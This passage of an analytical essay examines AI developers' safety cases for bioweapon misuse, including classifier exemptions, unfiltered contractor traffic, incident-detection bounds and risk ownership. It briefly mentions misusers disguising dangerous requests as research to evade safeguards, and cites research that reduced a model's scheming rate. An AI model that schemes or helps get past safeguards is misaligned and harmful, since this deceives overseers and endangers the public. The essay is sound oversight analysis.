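Exempt users make up a growing part of the risk. One life sciences company may have up to 10,000 users whose answers the classifiers do not restrict, and a few hundred people elsewhere are also exempt. Anthropic does not require classifiers for US government users with security clearance either, and it sets no limit on their number. For all these users, the classifiers' probability of failure on demand is 1, and protection depends mostly on vetting. If one approved user in 10,000 had harmful plans, the expected number at the life sciences company would be one if it had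 the full 10,000 users. Anthropic calls misuse of an exemption unlikely, "though not implausible", and expects to grant more exemptions. It redacted another exemption route entirely, so outsiders cannot judge that part of the argument.

The evidence about what the model could do without safeguards was also old by February. In an earlier trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 per cent, plus or minus 13 points, compared with 25 per cent for those using only the internet. The ratio is about 2.5, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but a score 13 points higher would put it at 3.0. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards anyway. It did not repeat the trial with Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February, because it reserves such trials for models that might not need those safeguards.

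A verbal risk level can also cover a wide range. Anthropic applies "very low but not negligible" both to the risk that its own models add and to the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, though the second could be several times the first. Without a number, neither risk can be compared with ONR's levels for nuclear accidents.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the period up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that a disclosure about misuse was more serious: for eleven months, the filters against biological weapons had not run on the company's chats with contractors.

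Anthropic introduced the upgraded classifiers in May 2025, so an eleven-month gap in using them must have included February 2026, when the company called the risk very low. Anthropic did not mention the contractors in its published list of exemptions that month. The output classifiers were down for the contractors for the whole eleven months, although Anthropic had written in 2025 that it expected such periods to be rare and that they would be worse than periods with a jailbreak available.

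This is a clear example of u, the harm through routes the case leaves out, because no test of the classifiers could have revealed traffic that never reached them. It does not show that a contractor obtained harmful help. Anthropic now warns investors that its protections could be bypassed or "fail to operate as intended", according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*.

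In the misalignment section of the August report, Anthropic states as a separate claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. Reviewers can therefore challenge that claim directly, though the list of routes to harm may still be incomplete. A similar claim about misuse would have had to cover every group of people with access to the models, including contractors.

### What a year without incidents can support

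A developer might hope to avoid all these assumptions by counting real cases of harm. Suppose that cases occur independently at a constant rate, and that the developer detects each with probability d. After T years with no confirmed case, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is

3/(d × T) cases a year.

After one year, the bound is about three cases a year if the developer detects every case, and about 30 if it detects one in ten. If nobody knows what fraction of cases the developer detects, the record gives no bound.

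Detecting a case requires somebody to notice the harm and trace it to the service. An epidemic would be hard to miss, but investigators might never learn that whoever caused it had used a language model. Many victims of fraud, by contrast, may not report it. Each type of harm therefore needs its own value of d.

Delays in discovering cases also weaken the record. If discovery always takes three months, a record checked at the end of the year covers only the first nine months, and the bound rises from three cases a year to four. If discovery takes eleven months, the record covers only one month, and the bound rises to 36 cases a year.

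Incident counts could not support the most important claim, that a rare catastrophe is rare enough, even if a developer detected every case. In the worked case, the threshold was 0.04 added successes a year. A developer would need 75 years without a case to support a rate that low, or 750 years if it detected one case in ten. No model stays in use for nearly that long. Incident counts can still show that a developer's estimate was much too low, and they can put an upper bound on the rate of common harms.

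### How much misuse developers detect

A developer can estimate d by testing its monitoring on people it knows are getting past the safeguards. Anthropic planned to do this in 2025 with the outside researchers it pays to find jailbreaks. If its monitoring flagged 90 of 100 such people, d would be about 0.9 for them, and the bound after a year without a case would be 3.3. d would probably be lower for real misusers, because the researchers use registered accounts and have no reason to hide. When Anthropic made this kind of monitoring a lower priority, it also reduced its chances of learning d.

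Comparing two sources of reports is another way to estimate the number of missed cases. Suppose monitoring finds 20 misusers, outside tips identify 10, and five appear in both lists. Monitoring found half of the people identified by tips, so if the two sources are independent, it probably found half of all misusers, which puts the total at 40. The two lists contain 25 different people, which leaves an estimated 15 missed. But careless misusers are likely to appear in both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

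Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) describes selected cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. According to the American news outlet WDBO, those involved ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored groups, and one case concerned a request for help making a virus more harmful. Anthropic also said it had blocked several accounts whose activity could have supported the development of biological weapons.

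These cases prove that d is above zero for at least some misusers. They can't be used to calculate a rate, because Anthropic chose which cases to publish and nobody knows how many it missed. If next year's report has twice as many cases, misuse may have increased or detection may have improved, and readers won't be able to tell which from the count alone.

Developers are probably worst at detecting the most dangerous people. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Suppose a developer detects 90 per cent of clumsy misusers and 5 per cent of skilled ones. A year without a confirmed case would then put an upper bound of 3.3 cases a year on harm by the clumsy group, but 60 on harm by the skilled group.

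Developers can also find it hard to monitor their own activities. In a letter from the US Congress, Rep. Casar's office objects that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's systems would ever have caught the break-ins during its model tests. The first break-in went unnoticed for about three months. The tests left complete transcripts on Anthropic's computers, which is more than an investigator would usually have after misuse by a stranger.

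### Outside reviews and legal duties

The AI Security Institute published *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation* to make tests of safeguards more rigorous. The institute offers the example safety case as one way to decide what test results are good enough. It expects some developers to need stricter thresholds than others and does not propose one for all of them.

Few companies have set a limit on the risk they will tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks.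 A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, but only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. The scores measure written commitments and involve judgement, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests.

Reviews of Anthropic's individual reports have been more favourable. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the research organisation METR questioned the methodology of the Risk Report but affirmed that the risk is low. These positions are compatible, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion, as it did for the accelerator at Brookhaven. But if reviewers accept the conclusion for other reasons, the argument has not established a bound. A developer that publishes more also gives its critics more to find. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found some of the August disclosures alarming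 but still thought better of the company for making them.

None of the three main sets of rules appears to require a numerical bound on misuse risk. As Stelling and colleagues explain, companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for risk management, while California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks were also a foundation for New York's RAISE Act. In California, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This could discourage companies from stating numbers, because a court could test a promise of "one in 10,000 a year" more easily than a promise of "low" risk.

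### The owner of the remaining risk

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case. Engineers develop a safety case from the start of design until the system is retired. Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly write theirs after training, and argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. By comparison, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

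Feakins and colleagues also object to how AI developers handle the risk that remains. In established practice, a named risk owner decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it, and the safety case records what people did about it. They think AI developers do this only implicitly, for instance when they describe a model's dangers and then release the model. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced a model's scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A proper record would state who had accepted the remaining share, and why.

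They do not claim that nuclear or aviation methods will transfer unchanged. They accept qualitative arguments and expect many quantitative methods to be hard to apply to AI systems. In their brief example of residual risk, they propose one safeguard, then another to cover the first one's weaknesses, but do not estimate what gets past both.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the best reply to the first objection in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. An argument from careful design therefore provides little evidence about abilities that nobody intended. Developers test late partly because much of the evidence does not exist earlier. Lee and colleagues want developers to update the safety case continually as they discover new abilities.

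This answers only part of the criticism. Developers make choices before training that affect misuse, and they could include those choices in the argument. Anthropic removed some training data to limit Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous abilities, but mentions this only in a short note. In that note, it adds that somebody who stole the model might be able to undo the effect. If Anthropic measured how much the removal reduced those abilities, it would have evidence about h1 that did not depend on the classifiers.

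The reply does not address the objection about ownership. A company that discovers an ability late can still name the person who accepts the resulting risk. Of the 12 companies, Anthropic comes closest to doing this, with a Responsible Scaling Officer who must investigate important changes and take corrective action within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75 per cent for having an executive risk officer, while the median company scored zero. But an owner has to know how much risk to accept, and "very low but not negligible" does not specify that. Under ALARP, the owner would also have to explain why the company had not done more, for example why it had not kept up its monitoring.

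### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

Naming an owner achieves little if that person cannot follow the safety argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system. Companies are under pressure to decide quickly, and an AI system can now write a coherent-looking case that no person has thought through.

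They propose two documents. The first, an Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. Among other things, its writers must list the simplifications in the argument and show that each is close enough to the truth. Anthropic's assumption that a misuser needs weeks of guidance would be an obvious one to list.

In the second, a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand the decision, how it was framed, the safety argument, and the system in its setting. For each of these, they must be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. An examiner could ask, for instance, how the risk would change if one afternoon's answers were enough for a whole project. The decision-maker must also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

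Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI model to write code for its robots. They started from a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025, which deals with scheming rather than misuse and so contains no figure for residual assistance. Applying the method led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. They also applied the method to the much more uncertain argument that building superhuman AI would kill everyone.

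Better understanding could reduce the chance that a developer relies on a flawed argument, though it would not reduce q or h2. In the earlier example, an outside reviewer estimated a 5 per cent chance that a safety case was unsound and a one-in-50 chance of disaster if it was, so the risk was at least one in 1,000. If closer examination lowered the 5 per cent to 2 per cent, the minimum risk would fall to one in 2,500. Whether the method can achieve this is unknown, because Barrett and colleagues have designed the tests of understanding but have not yet given them to anyone.
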